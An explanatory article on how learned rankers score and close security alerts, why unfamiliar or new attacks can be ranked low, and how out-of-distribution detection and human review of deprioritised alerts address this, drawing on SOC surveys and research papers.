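# Out-of-distribution detection in learned security triage and human review of deprioritised alerts

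## How security alerts are scored, ranked and closed

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. In computer security, the model is often a ranker, which scores alerts. An alert is a notice from a security tool that one or more logged events may be part of an attack. Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read, so they use the scores to choose which ones a person sees first. Some teams also let the system close the lowest-scoring alerts unread. If a new kind of attack gets a low score, analysts may miss it. Teams can reduce this risk by sending unfamiliar alerts to an analyst regardless of score and by having people read some of the lowest-scoring alerts.

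This work takes place in a security operations center (SOC), the in-house or outsourced unit that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and responds to attacks. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC was two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, which has three tiers. First-tier analysts do triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert or escalate it. Second-tier analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and the third tier does forensics and hunts for attackers.

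A first-tier analyst opens an alert, looks up the machine and the user, reads the log entries around the event and checks whether the activity has an ordinary explanation. Many alerts are benign triggers, meaning the rule fired correctly but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule may detect a vulnerable version of Java on an old system that cannot run without it.

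### One alert, from log entry to outcome

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois with a nine-person SOC. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server where one username had no password. By 03:44, the attacker had downloaded three files to the server and was using it to scan machines elsewhere on the internet.

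The center's network monitor, an open-source program named Zeek, logs such connections. A rule engine compares the logs with detection rules, which are written conditions for raising an alert. The server met one of these conditions by contacting 250 different hosts on the same port within five seconds. The resulting alert included a time, the network addresses involved and a category. It was the first alert of the incident because the break-in itself had matched no rule.

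Alerts from network monitors, endpoint software and other tools normally go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central store with a dashboard for analysts. Since 2020 the center has also used a router that automatically blocks an address when an alert matches a high-confidence pattern. From December 2020 to July 2022 it handled 6.5 million of 14.4 million alerts, or 44.9%, without an analyst.

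The alerts about the database server had to wait for a human to review them. The server produced 1,100 alerts in under four hours, whereas the average host produced 0.14 in a four-hour window. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and isolated the server, and about an hour later outside vendors confirmed that one of the files was malicious. If the analyst had judged the scanning harmless, the alerts would have been closed as benign.

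An alert's place in the queue, and so how long it waits, depends on its score. The simplest score is the severity level assigned by the rule's author. Sigma, a common format for detection rules, has five levels from informational to critical. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) converts these to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A severity score is the same each time the rule fires, whatever else is happening on the machine, so Uetz and colleagues also tested formulas that use context. These raise an alert's score when many alerts, or many different kinds of alert, affect the same host in a short period, and when that type of alert is rare. The first of these formulas would have moved the database server up the queue minute by minute.

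### How a ranker learns from analysts

People wrote those formulas by hand. A supervised ranker instead derives its scoring from past triage. Each old alert becomes a row of numbers, or features: which rule fired, at what severity, at what hour, on what kind of machine, after how many other alerts. Beside each row stands a label, 1 if an analyst escalated the alert and 0 if an analyst closed it. Training starts from arbitrary settings and adjusts them until the model's scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. A common measure of disagreement is the log loss, averaged over all training alerts:

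loss for one alert = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and p is the score, between 0 and 1. For an alert that analysts escalated, the loss is about 0.01 if the model scores it 0.99 and about 4.6 if the model scores it 0.01. Because so few alerts are escalated, a model can reach a low average loss by scoring nearly everything near zero, so developers often give extra weight to errors on escalated alerts. The security company Sophos trained its triage system, AACT, on its own analysts' decisions.

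The labels are analysts' opinions, which limits what a ranker can learn. Ndichu and colleagues use separate symbols for an alert's true nature and the analyst's verdict, and they allow for alerts with no verdict. The verdicts can differ widely from the truth. Of the 14.4 million alerts at the supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues traced 49% to benign triggers and 27% to failed attacks. They could not establish the cause of another 24%, and they accept that these may include attacks the SOC missed. Failed attacks are also hard to label consistently, since one analyst may escalate a hostile scan that achieved nothing and another may close it.

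A ranker also cannot score an attack that raised no alert. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to write detection rules, repeats an earlier criticism that machine learning in SOCs is an "end of pipe" solution, meaning that it starts from whatever the rules produce. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks at the supercomputing center, 4 of which could not be detected from network alerts.

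Once every alert has a score, a team can use the scores to order the queue. Analysts start at the top and work down until they run out of time. The number of alerts they can handle in a day is called the analyst budget. On a quiet day they may reach alerts they would normally leave. Alternatively, the team can set a threshold and have the system close every alert below it as "benign". Closed alerts leave the queue, so analysts won't reach them even on a quiet day. The same ranker can be used both ways, but its mistakes have different results. If it scores an attack too low, analysts working through an ordered queue will review it late, perhaps too late, but if the system has closed the alert, nobody will see it unless someone goes looking. Uetz and colleagues prefer ordering because thresholds set by hand usually produce too many alerts for review or too few.

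### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and that 10 of them come from real attacks. The system escalates some and closes the rest, with these results:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The usual error measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | What it is | Here |
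|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real attacks that the system escalates | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| False-negative rate | Share of real attacks that the system closes | 1 / 10 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign alerts that the system escalates | 100 / 9,990 = 1% |
| Precision | Share of escalated alerts that are real attacks | 9 / 109 = 8.3% |
| False omission rate | Share of closed alerts that are real attacks | 1 / 9,891 = 0.01% |

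With 9,990 benign alerts and 10 real ones a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms. Even if the system escalated all 10 real alerts, only about one escalated alert in eleven would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Ignoring this arithmetic is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied it to a detector that examines every packet of network traffic. At one organisation's 2011 traffic volume, false alarms on 0.37% of packets would total roughly 443,000 an hour. If each analyst cleared 12 an hour, the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on shift. Triage starts with alerts instead of packets, but the base rate is still very low. Yang and colleagues tied 1,114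 of their 14.4 million alerts to successful attacks, about 0.01%, which is well below the 0.1% assumed in the example above.

Erbacher also argues against accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, as a measure for security work. The system in the table is 98.99% accurate, but a system that closed all 10,000 alerts would be 99.9% accurate and catch no attacks. The false omission rate can mislead too, because attacks are rare. For the system that closes everything, it is only 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Erbacher found that papers use "false alarm rate" inconsistently, for the false-positive rate, the complement of precision and even the false-negative rate.

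A false-negative rate also depends on whether it counts attacks or alerts. The database break-in set off 1,101 alerts, including one about the attacker's own address, so it appears to account for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks in that period. A system that escalated those 1,101 alerts and closed the other 13 would have a false-negative rate of 1.2% by alert, but it could have missed every other attack.

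AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the whole ranking, without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the queue to the bottom. The table gives a single point on that curve. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign alert, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means a ranking no better than a random one.

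AUROC is an average over the queue, so it can hide where individual attacks rank, which is what analysts most need to know. If nine of the ten attacks outscore every benign alert and the tenth ranks last, the AUROC is 0.90. It is also 0.90 if all ten attacks rank together, directly below 999 benign alerts. A team that reads the top 109 alerts finds nine attacks in the first case and none in the second. Uetz and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.92 for their combined formulas over eight sets of alerts, against 0.72 for severity levels alone. That is a large improvement in ordering, mostly on testbed data, but it doesn't show where the worst-placed attacks ranked.

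### How much goes unread

No independent study in this literature measures the share of alerts that nobody reads. The closest evidence comes from the supercomputing center's logs. After automatic blocking, about 13,764 network alerts a day remained for nine people, who also handled alerts from other tools. If all nine spent eight hours only on triage, at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, they would get through 864, or about 6%. The share that received some human attention was probably higher, since an analyst can dismiss a thousand near-identical alerts together, but the team cannot have read most of the alerts individually. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, similarly calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts.

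Direct estimates of how many alerts go uninvestigated come from vendor-funded surveys and vary widely. Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, had the research firm ViB survey 250 security and IT professionals, who left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources (Davison, 2026, *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*). Despite the article's headline, that is lower than the roughly 40% found in the company's earlier survey (Prophet Security, *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*). A survey by Dropzone AI, a competitor, found that 55% of alerts were "never investigated or validated" (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). In Vectra AI's survey of 1,450 security professionals on detection and response, 63% of alerts went unaddressed, according to Techzine. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649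 practitioners for the vendor Crogl and found that teams investigate 37% of their daily alerts (BriefGlance, 2026, *AI Overload*).

Each survey's sponsor sells a remedy for unread alerts. Respondents were estimating, and someone may have glanced at an alert counted as "uninvestigated". The surveys support the claim that a substantial share of alerts is not investigated, but their figures differ too much to support any particular percentage.

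### How far automatic closure has spread

AI use is common in SOCs by late 2026, but it is little evidence of who closes the alerts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners, which the security vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored. Of these practitioners, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The survey did not ask about automatic closure. In the Dropzone AI survey, 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations, but a person may still make the final decision.

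*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of its 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Excluding pilots, at most 40% could have AI that closes alerts unread, and the true share may be far lower, since a team can run AI without letting it close anything. Prophet Security, which sells such systems, commissioned the survey.

Other evidence suggests that full automation is a minority practice. In a survey by Darktrace, another vendor, 14% of security professionals let AI take remediation actions on its own, such as disconnecting a machine, and 70% require human approval. But remediation is more drastic than closing an alert, so a team may well forbid AI to remediate and still let it close alerts. AI SOC agents are stand-alone systems that typically use a language model to investigate alerts across a team's tools. Dropzone AI quotes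 a 2026 estimate by the research firm Gartner that these agents have reached 1% to 5% of their market, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing products.

All these figures concern AI. For years before AI was used, fixed rules had been closing alerts that nobody read, as with the 44.9% at the supercomputing center. None of the surveys measures how many alerts a learned system closes without human review.

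## What makes an alert unfamiliar to a model

A ranker learns from past alerts sampled from a training distribution, P(x, y), where x is an alert's features and y is its label. The distribution describes how often each combination of features occurs and how often alerts with those features turn out to be attacks. An alert is unfamiliar to the ranker, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different distribution.

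An alert can be familiar to a model without exactly matching any training example. Almost every alert has a new timestamp, and many come from a machine that has not raised that alert before. If a rule fires daily on laptops in the sales office, the first such alert from a newly issued sales laptop is still familiar.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines new data as in-distribution when P(x, y) is the same as in training, and as out-of-distribution when it is not. This definition is easier to apply to a stream of alerts than to a single alert because it compares two whole datasets, which may overlap. If a company doubles its staff, its stream of alerts changes, but an individual failed login looks the same as before. For a single alert, a detector can only estimate how much that alert differs from the training data.

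### Three kinds of change

The distribution is the product of two quantities:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here P(x) is how often alerts with features x arrive, and P(y | x) is the chance that such an alert has label y, such as "attack". Either can change without the other.

Suppose an alert for remote use of an administration tool fires 200 times a month, and 2 of the 200 come from attacks. The company then acquires a larger one, and the alert fires 2,000 times a month, with 20 from attacks. This is known activity in a new proportion, which researchers call covariate shift. The mix of alerts, P(x), has changed, but the chance that this alert comes from an attack is still 1%. Known activity can also take a new form. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, gives the example of harmless programs whose updates change the features that a detector measures.

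The balance between attacks and benign alerts can also shift. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports that the share of alerts that were threats at an Indonesian government health agency fell from 80.5% in November 2025 to 55.5% in January 2026. (The supercomputing center's far lower share counted only successful attacks.) Even if threats and benign alerts each looked the same as before, an alert with a 90% chance of being a threat in November would, by Bayes' rule, have a 73% chance in January.

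A new class is a kind of activity absent from the training data, such as an attack technique nobody had used before or the alerts from a newly installed security product. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes finding new classes, or semantic shift, as the main aim of out-of-distribution detection. For most tasks, it counts an input as out-of-distribution only if the input's correct label is missing from the training labels. A food classifier, for instance, has no correct label for a selfie. That test does not suit a ranker with only two labels, because new malware still belongs under "attack", so in triage a class has to mean a kind of activity, such as password guessing or data theft. The paper also gives a broader definition that fits triage better, covering any input to which the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise.

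The meaning of a familiar alert can also change. Suppose the administration-tool alert still fires 200 times a month with the same features, but attackers have adopted the tool and 60 of the 200 are now attacks. P(y | x) has risen from 1% to 30%, while P(x) is unchanged. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), on phishing detection, lists this as "conditional change". An out-of-distribution score calculated from the features will not change, because the alerts have the same features as those in training. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) argues that such changes are harder to observe and more damaging than changes in frequency.

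Something similar happened in March 2023 to 3CX, which sells internet telephone software. Attackers had tampered with its desktop app, and CERT NZ's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023) warned that the compromised versions carried a digital signature. Antivirus products were detecting the activity by 22 March, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*. The company's chief executive told The Register that his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines. When the site cleared it, they took the alert for a false positive, which he called "not unusual for VoIP apps" in remarks reposted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The support team took no action for a week, according to an Ars Technica report relayed by Dissent (2023) in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*.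 People made this mistake, but a ranker trained on the same history of false positives might well have made it too. The example is imperfect because these alerts may have differed in detail from the earlier false ones.

Researchers name these changes inconsistently. Security researchers commonly call all of them concept drift, as *ADAPT* notes. Tamang and colleagues group new classes and changed meanings together as changes in P(y | x). *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), on network intrusions, likewise gives a novel attack as its example of concept drift. For triage it is better to separate new classes from changed meanings, because a new class usually alters the features, which a detector can look for, whereas a changed meaning may not.

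### Unfamiliar and malicious

Familiar and unfamiliar alerts both include malicious and benign ones, because whether an alert is unfamiliar depends on the model's training data, while whether it is malicious depends on what someone was doing.

| Source of the alert | Familiar to the model? | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|
| New malware | No | Yes |
| Company-wide software rollout | No | No |
| Stolen credentials used at normal hours | Yes | Yes |
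| Nightly backup | Yes | No |

Suppose new malware runs on a laptop and triggers a general rule about programs that disable logging. Neither the program nor the order of its actions appears in the training data, so the alert is unfamiliar to the model, and an out-of-distribution detector should flag it.

The same detector would flag alerts from the software rollout. If the IT department installs a new remote-support program on 3,000 laptops overnight and each installation sets off an alert, the model receives 3,000 unfamiliar alerts, all of them benign. Once analysts have labelled them and engineers have retrained the model, alerts from the next rollout of that program will be familiar.

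Attacks that use stolen credentials are harder to detect. For example, an attacker might log in at 10 a.m. as an employee who travels often and regularly sets off "new location" alerts. The alert has the same features as dozens that analysts have closed, so measuring unfamiliarity doesn't help. An analyst would need other information to recognise the attack, perhaps from a call to the employee.

The nightly backup sets off an alert for a large data transfer at 2 a.m., and the detector is right not to flag that alert as unfamiliar. But an attacker who stole data through the backup account at the same hour could set off much the same alert.

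Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace the belief in intrusion detection that unusual activity is malicious to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who expected attacks on a computer to involve abnormal use of it. They argue that this assumption fails on networks. In a 1990 study they cite, every anomaly on a computer science department's network had a harmless cause, such as a new protocol or a graduate student's project. A 2005 study found eight kinds of network anomaly, only four of them potentially malicious.

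Attacks can also be ordinary. Gates and Taylor cite a day when scanners tried to connect to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory about 8 million times, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. That figure is two decades old, but failed attacks were also common among the supercomputing center's more recent alerts. Sites also define "malicious" differently. For example, a military network may forbid peer-to-peer file sharing that a university allows.

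### Rare, anomalous and uncertain alerts

An alert can be rare without being unfamiliar. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, call a sequence of events rare if it makes up 0.5% or less of the training data, and foreign if it never occurs there. An alert that fires twice a year, perhaps when a certificate expires, is rare, but a long enough training history will include it. If the two alerts come six months apart, a 270-day history, the length Ghifiardi and Rachman used, always contains at least one, while a 90-day history has about an even chance of containing any. A ranker may still score the alert badly, since one or two examples give it little to learn from.

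An anomalous alert departs from some standard of normal, which may not be the training data. The database server's burst of alerts during the 2021 break-in was anomalous compared with other hosts, but each alert came from an existing rule, so a ranker could have had plenty of training examples of them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues point out that outlier detection has no separate training set; it looks for odd items within a single collection. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) distinguishes an anomaly, which comes from a different distribution, from an outlier, which is merely improbable, and from a novelty, which lies in a new region of the data. Many researchers, however, use "anomaly" and "novelty" interchangeably.

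Uncertainty concerns the choice between labels, and it can be high even for a familiar alert. Suppose that analysts escalated half of 1,000 near-identical failed scans and closed the rest. The log loss on those alerts is lowest when the ranker scores them 0.5, the most uncertain score, and another 1,000 examples with the same split would not change that. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently give one of those labels to an airplane.

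### Reference data, features and unit

When a firm monitors several customers, an alert may be routine at one and new at another. The alert is familiar to a model trained on both customers' data but unfamiliar to a model trained only on the second customer's. Both classifications are correct for their training data, but pooling the data can hide an event that matters at one site, such as the first use of file-sharing software at a military site.

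Ghifiardi and Rachman applied two anomaly detectors trained at a telecommunications operator to the health agency's alerts without retraining them. Both had an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than random ordering. This is weak evidence that the activity itself was unfamiliar, because the two organisations also recorded alerts in different formats. The researchers had to put the agency's credibility rating in the column that held an alert's direction at the operator, and the two sets of values hardly overlapped, so an alert could look unfamiliar because of this substitution alone. Ndichu and colleagues list generalisation across environments as a persistent gap in research on alert screening.

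Reference data can differ even within one organisation. At the operator, Ghifiardi and Rachman trained one detector on all past alerts and the other only on those that analysts had confirmed as benign. They compared the 32 groups of alerts that each detector scored highest and found no overlap. They attribute this to the detectors' different methods, but the difference in training data may also have contributed.

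Both detectors described an alert with seven features: its category, its direction, whether it named a source machine, whether it named a destination machine, whether it involved a login, and two numbers for the hour of day. The operator's 74,909 test alerts reduced to 503 distinct combinations of these features, an average of about 149 alerts for each. A new kind of attack would be unfamiliar only if it produced a new combination. Removing the category left 192 combinations. Adding detail increases the number of combinations, and if the features included exact times and the fingerprint of every file, nearly every alert would be new.

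The features a neural network learns may not capture what makes an input new. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance in the network's features separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not learned the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, because its task did not require them.

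Whether an alert is unfamiliar also depends on whether the detector examines one alert, all the alerts from a machine, or a sequence. An employee may log in, compress a folder and upload a file on any working day, but doing all three in that order within a minute may be new. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes such cases as group anomalies and gives the example of fake accounts on a social network, which can look normal individually but have abnormally dense links to one another. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) distinguishes these from contextual anomalies, in which a single event is odd only in its setting, such as a nightly backup that runs at noon.

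Tan and Maxion measured how window length affects stide, a detector that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Stide slides a fixed-length window along normal data, stores every sequence it contains, and then flags any sequence in new data that is not in the store. They generated a million training symbols, 98% of them the numbers 1 to 8 repeated in order. They also built test sequences of two to nine symbols that never occurred in training, although every shorter part of them did. Stide detected a sequence only when its window was at least as long as the sequence. For example, a window of five misses a new sequence of six because every five-symbol part of it is already in the store.

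Earlier researchers had found that stide needed a window of at least six calls to detect every attack in one collection, but they didn't know why. Tan and Maxion attributed this minimum to a single attack whose shortest new sequence was six calls long.

Calling an alert "unfamiliar" is incomplete without naming the reference data, the features and the unit. A complete claim might be that five alerts from one machine, described by rule, user role and order, are unlike any sequence from the same customer in the past 270 days. Whoever builds a detector has to specify all three, because changing any one can make the same activity familiar.

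## Why an unfamiliar attack can be ranked low

A ranker gives a score to every alert it receives, including alerts unlike anything in its training data. The argument that it may score a new attack too low has three premises:

1. Training fits the scores to past alerts.
2. When an alert is unlike those past alerts, its score depends on the features it shares with them, on default values for missing information, or on extrapolation.
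3. Most past alerts were benign.

If all three conditions hold, a new attack can get a score typical of benign alerts, though it may not. The conditions fit some systems better than others.

### Scores fitted to past alerts

The log loss is computed only on the training alerts. Two rankers can therefore have the same loss even if one gives a new kind of alert a score of 0.02 and the other gives it 0.9. The training data give no reason to prefer either score.

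The limits of relying on the past are easiest to see in a very simple model, which gives each alert the label that analysts gave the previous alert on the same subject, such as web requests from one block of addresses. In *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma tested this model on 610,757 alerts from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Its labels matched the analysts' on 99.57% of the alerts they closed and 94.27% of those they escalated.

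This model can never catch an isolated attack alert, or the first in a run of them, because the label before it is always "closed". It missed 1,795 of the 31,349 escalated alerts, about one in 17, and the miss rate was this low only because attack alerts tend to arrive in bursts. When analysts labelled every other alert and the model labelled the rest, the misses fell to 883, because about half of the first alerts went to a person.

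Most rankers use more information than one previous label, but many still rely heavily on past triage. For example, in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, which describes a Sophos system, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) assume that analysts' past decisions on similar alerts predict their next ones. AACT's score depends most on how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category for the same customer, and a new category has no such record.

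### Features shared with benign alerts

AACT's model consists of decision trees, which put each alert through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it arrived at night, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. The leaf's score comes from the training alerts that reached it. The tree has no branch for alerts unlike its training data, so even a very strange alert reaches a leaf and gets that leaf's score.

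Suppose the new malware triggers a general rule about programs that disable logging. In the training data, that rule fired 400 times, mostly because of maintenance scripts, and analysts escalated 4 of the alerts. If the malware runs under an administrator's account during working hours, as the scripts did, its alert may reach the same leaf of the decision tree and get a score of about 0.01. The tree has no test for whether the file is new. Adding the file's fingerprint as a feature might not help, because the training data contain no examples with that fingerprint.

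### Missing history and default values

A ranker also needs a value for every feature, even one that it cannot calculate. AACT's most influential feature is an investigation rate, which it calculates over the past 1, 7 and 30 days:

rate = alerts investigated / alerts resolved

If analysts dismissed a category of alert 500 times and never investigated it, its investigation rate is 0 / 500, or 0. If the category has never appeared, the rate is 0 / 0, which is undefined, and AACT sets it to 0. The model therefore receives the same number for a category that analysts always dismiss and one that is new to them. If two such alerts match on every other feature, they get the same score. Unresolved alerts do not count towards the rate, so the problem can continue after the first alert. If a new attack produces 50 alerts in ten minutes, all 50 may have a rate of 0 because no analyst has resolved one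 yet.

Turcotte and colleagues suggest a more principled alternative, a Bayesian prior. This in effect adds some imaginary past alerts to every category, so that the rate starts at a chosen value and moves as real decisions accumulate:

rate = (k + m · w) / (n + w)

Here k is the number of alerts investigated, n is the number resolved, m is the prior's mean and w is its weight, measured in imaginary alerts. In the Sophos training data, analysts investigated 161,886 of 474,034 alerts, so a reasonable mean is 0.34. With a weight of 10, chosen here for illustration, the prior has these effects:

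| History of the category | Rate with missing values set to 0 | Rate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen (0 of 0) | 0 | 3.4 / 10 = 0.34 |
| Dismissed 10 times (0 of 10) | 0 | 3.4 / 20 = 0.17 |
| Dismissed 500 times (0 of 500) | 0 | 3.4 / 510 = 0.007 |
| Investigated once (1 of 1) | 1 | 4.4 / 11 = 0.40 |

The new category now differs clearly from the one that analysts always dismiss. But these rates are inputs to the ranker, so the final scores could not reflect the difference until engineers retrained the ranker on them.

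The repair also depends on the prior's mean. At a SOC that escalates one alert in 1,000, the same method would give a new category a rate of 0.001 and the dismissed category 0.00002. Both are close to zero, so the ranker might still score them similarly. The team could instead base the mean on how often first-time alerts proved worth investigating, or add a feature that records whether the category has any history.

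In the Sophos data, sparse history affects many categories but few alerts. Six months of alerts fell into 4,002 categories, of which 2,246 accounted for 99.8% of the alerts. The other 1,756 categories shared roughly 2,400 alerts, or between one and two each on average. Some of these categories came from badly formatted alert titles rather than new kinds of activity.

Other features in AACT may partly compensate. The most direct is the time since the category last appeared for that customer, but the model can learn from it only if the training data includes long-absent or first-time alerts that analysts investigated. Another is the category's investigation rate across all customers, which helps only if another customer has already had the alert. A third is the number of alerts in the category over the past day, but this is 0 both for a new category and for one that analysts dismissed 500 times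 last month and that has not appeared since yesterday. Turcotte and colleagues report a low overall false-negative rate but no separate rate for categories without history, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

Another default in AACT could have a similar effect. One feature records how far an attack has progressed, on a scale of 1 to 14 taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An alert with no stage label gets a 0. These labels are often missing or wrong, so an alert from the last stage of an attack may get a lower value than one from the first.

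A system can also leave unfamiliar alerts without a score. DeepCase, an earlier triage system, does this when its model's confidence is low or when an alert sequence is too far from any group that analysts have labelled. Turcotte and colleagues tested it on simulated attacks against eight test networks. On average, it left 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unscored, and 6,389 of those, or 75%, belonged to attacks. DeepCase caught 93% of the attack alerts that it scored, but only 67% of all attack alerts. Closing the unscored alerts as benign would have hidden thousands of attack alerts. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of unfamiliar alerts on live networks, where software rollouts and other harmless changes also cause them.

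### Extrapolation

Some new alerts have feature values outside the range in the training data. If the largest data transfer in training was 5 gigabytes, a decision tree treats a transfer of 500 gigabytes exactly like one of 5, because none of its tests can separate them. A neural network calculates a new score for the larger transfer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on how neural networks generalise, explains that a network may extend the last straight segment of the function it has fitted. The score may then keep falling as transfers get larger if the largest ones in training were mostly backups, or keep rising if they were mostly thefts.

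The other outcome is that the network falls back on a constant answer. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, for example when sketches replaced photographs, the predictions moved towards a single answer, close to the one that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. They found that unfamiliar inputs produce a weaker signal in the network's later layers, so the output depends mostly on constants learned in training.

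If a classifier had to give the same answer for every input, the best answer would be the proportion of each label in its training data. A ranker trained on 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts would therefore drift towards a score of 0.001 on unfamiliar alerts, which most teams would treat as benign. For the Sophos training data, the corresponding score is 0.34. *Exactness at Inference* argues that this fallback can be more dangerous than a runaway value because people are less likely to suspect a plausible number.

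The evidence for this pattern does not come from security alerts. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to it, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the network. They studied inputs with very many dimensions, whereas AACT has 29 features, most of them rates between 0 and 1, and its trees cannot extrapolate a trend. Default values are a more likely cause of error in AACT.

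### A mostly benign history

The premise that most past alerts were benign holds for the Sandia data, where a system that closed every alert would have agreed with the analysts 94.87% of the time. It holds less well for the Sophos training data, where analysts investigated about a third of the alerts. It was false at the Indonesian health agency, where most alerts in November 2025 were threats. If a ranker trained on that month's alerts fell back on the average for an unfamiliar alert, it would escalate that alert.

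Developers often give attacks extra weight, which can also remove the benign majority's influence on the average. With balanced weights, all attacks together count as much as all benign alerts together, and the best constant score rises to 0.5. But weighting only multiplies existing examples. If a dataset has four benign alerts for every attack, each attack counts four times. A leaf with 100 benign alerts and 5 attacks would then score 20 / 120, or 0.17, instead of 0.05, but a leaf with no attacks would still score 0.

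A new attack's score depends more on the labels of the training alerts it most resembles than on which label is most common overall. If nearly all of those similar alerts were labelled benign, the attack can score low even when the training data as a whole are balanced.

### A test with two held-out attack types

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that partly separates these effects. The test used CICIDS-2017, a public dataset of five days of traffic on a controlled network. Each record is a flow, a summary of one network connection. The researchers removed two attack types, Infiltration and Bot, from the training data. Infiltration imitated normal web sessions, while in Bot, infected machines contacted their controller at a low rate. The researchers trained two kinds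 of tree-based model, LightGBM and random forest, each on three sets of features and with balanced weights.

The test set contained 2 Infiltration flows, 157 Bot flows and 182,177 benign flows. None of the six models detected any of the 159 attack flows at its normal threshold. Because the weights were balanced, the benign majority cannot fully explain this result. Bouke and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the structure of the traffic, which differed from the floods and scans in the training data, but they did not test this separately.

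All six models nevertheless had a weighted F1 score between 0.974 and 0.998. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The weighted version averages the F1 scores for benign and attack flows in proportion to the number of each. Benign flows made up 99.9% of the test set, so the attacks had almost no effect on the result. A model that labelled every flow benign would have scored 0.9987, slightly above the best of the six.

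The sample has only two Infiltration flows, and a detector that normally catches half of such flows would miss both one time in four. There are 157 Bot flows, but all the Bot traffic in the dataset dates from a single day, so they amount to little more than one attack. The number of benign flows equals the total in the researchers' main sample, and the paper does not state whether the models had trained on any of them. If they had, the false-positive rate and AUROC would look better than they should.

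#### How the ranking can outlast the threshold

LightGBM trained on conventional features had an AUROC of 0.755 in the same test. This is compatible with zero detections because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If every benign flow scored 0.001 and every attack scored 0.1, the AUROC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would detect none of the attacks. An unfamiliar attack may share enough with past attacks to score above most benign flows, but not enough to reach the threshold.

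Lowering the threshold would not have helped much. With an AUROC of 0.755, an attack ranked on average below about 44,600 of the 182,177 benign flows, far more than analysts could review. The random forest trained on the same features did worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.431, so it tended to rank the held-out attacks below benign flows.

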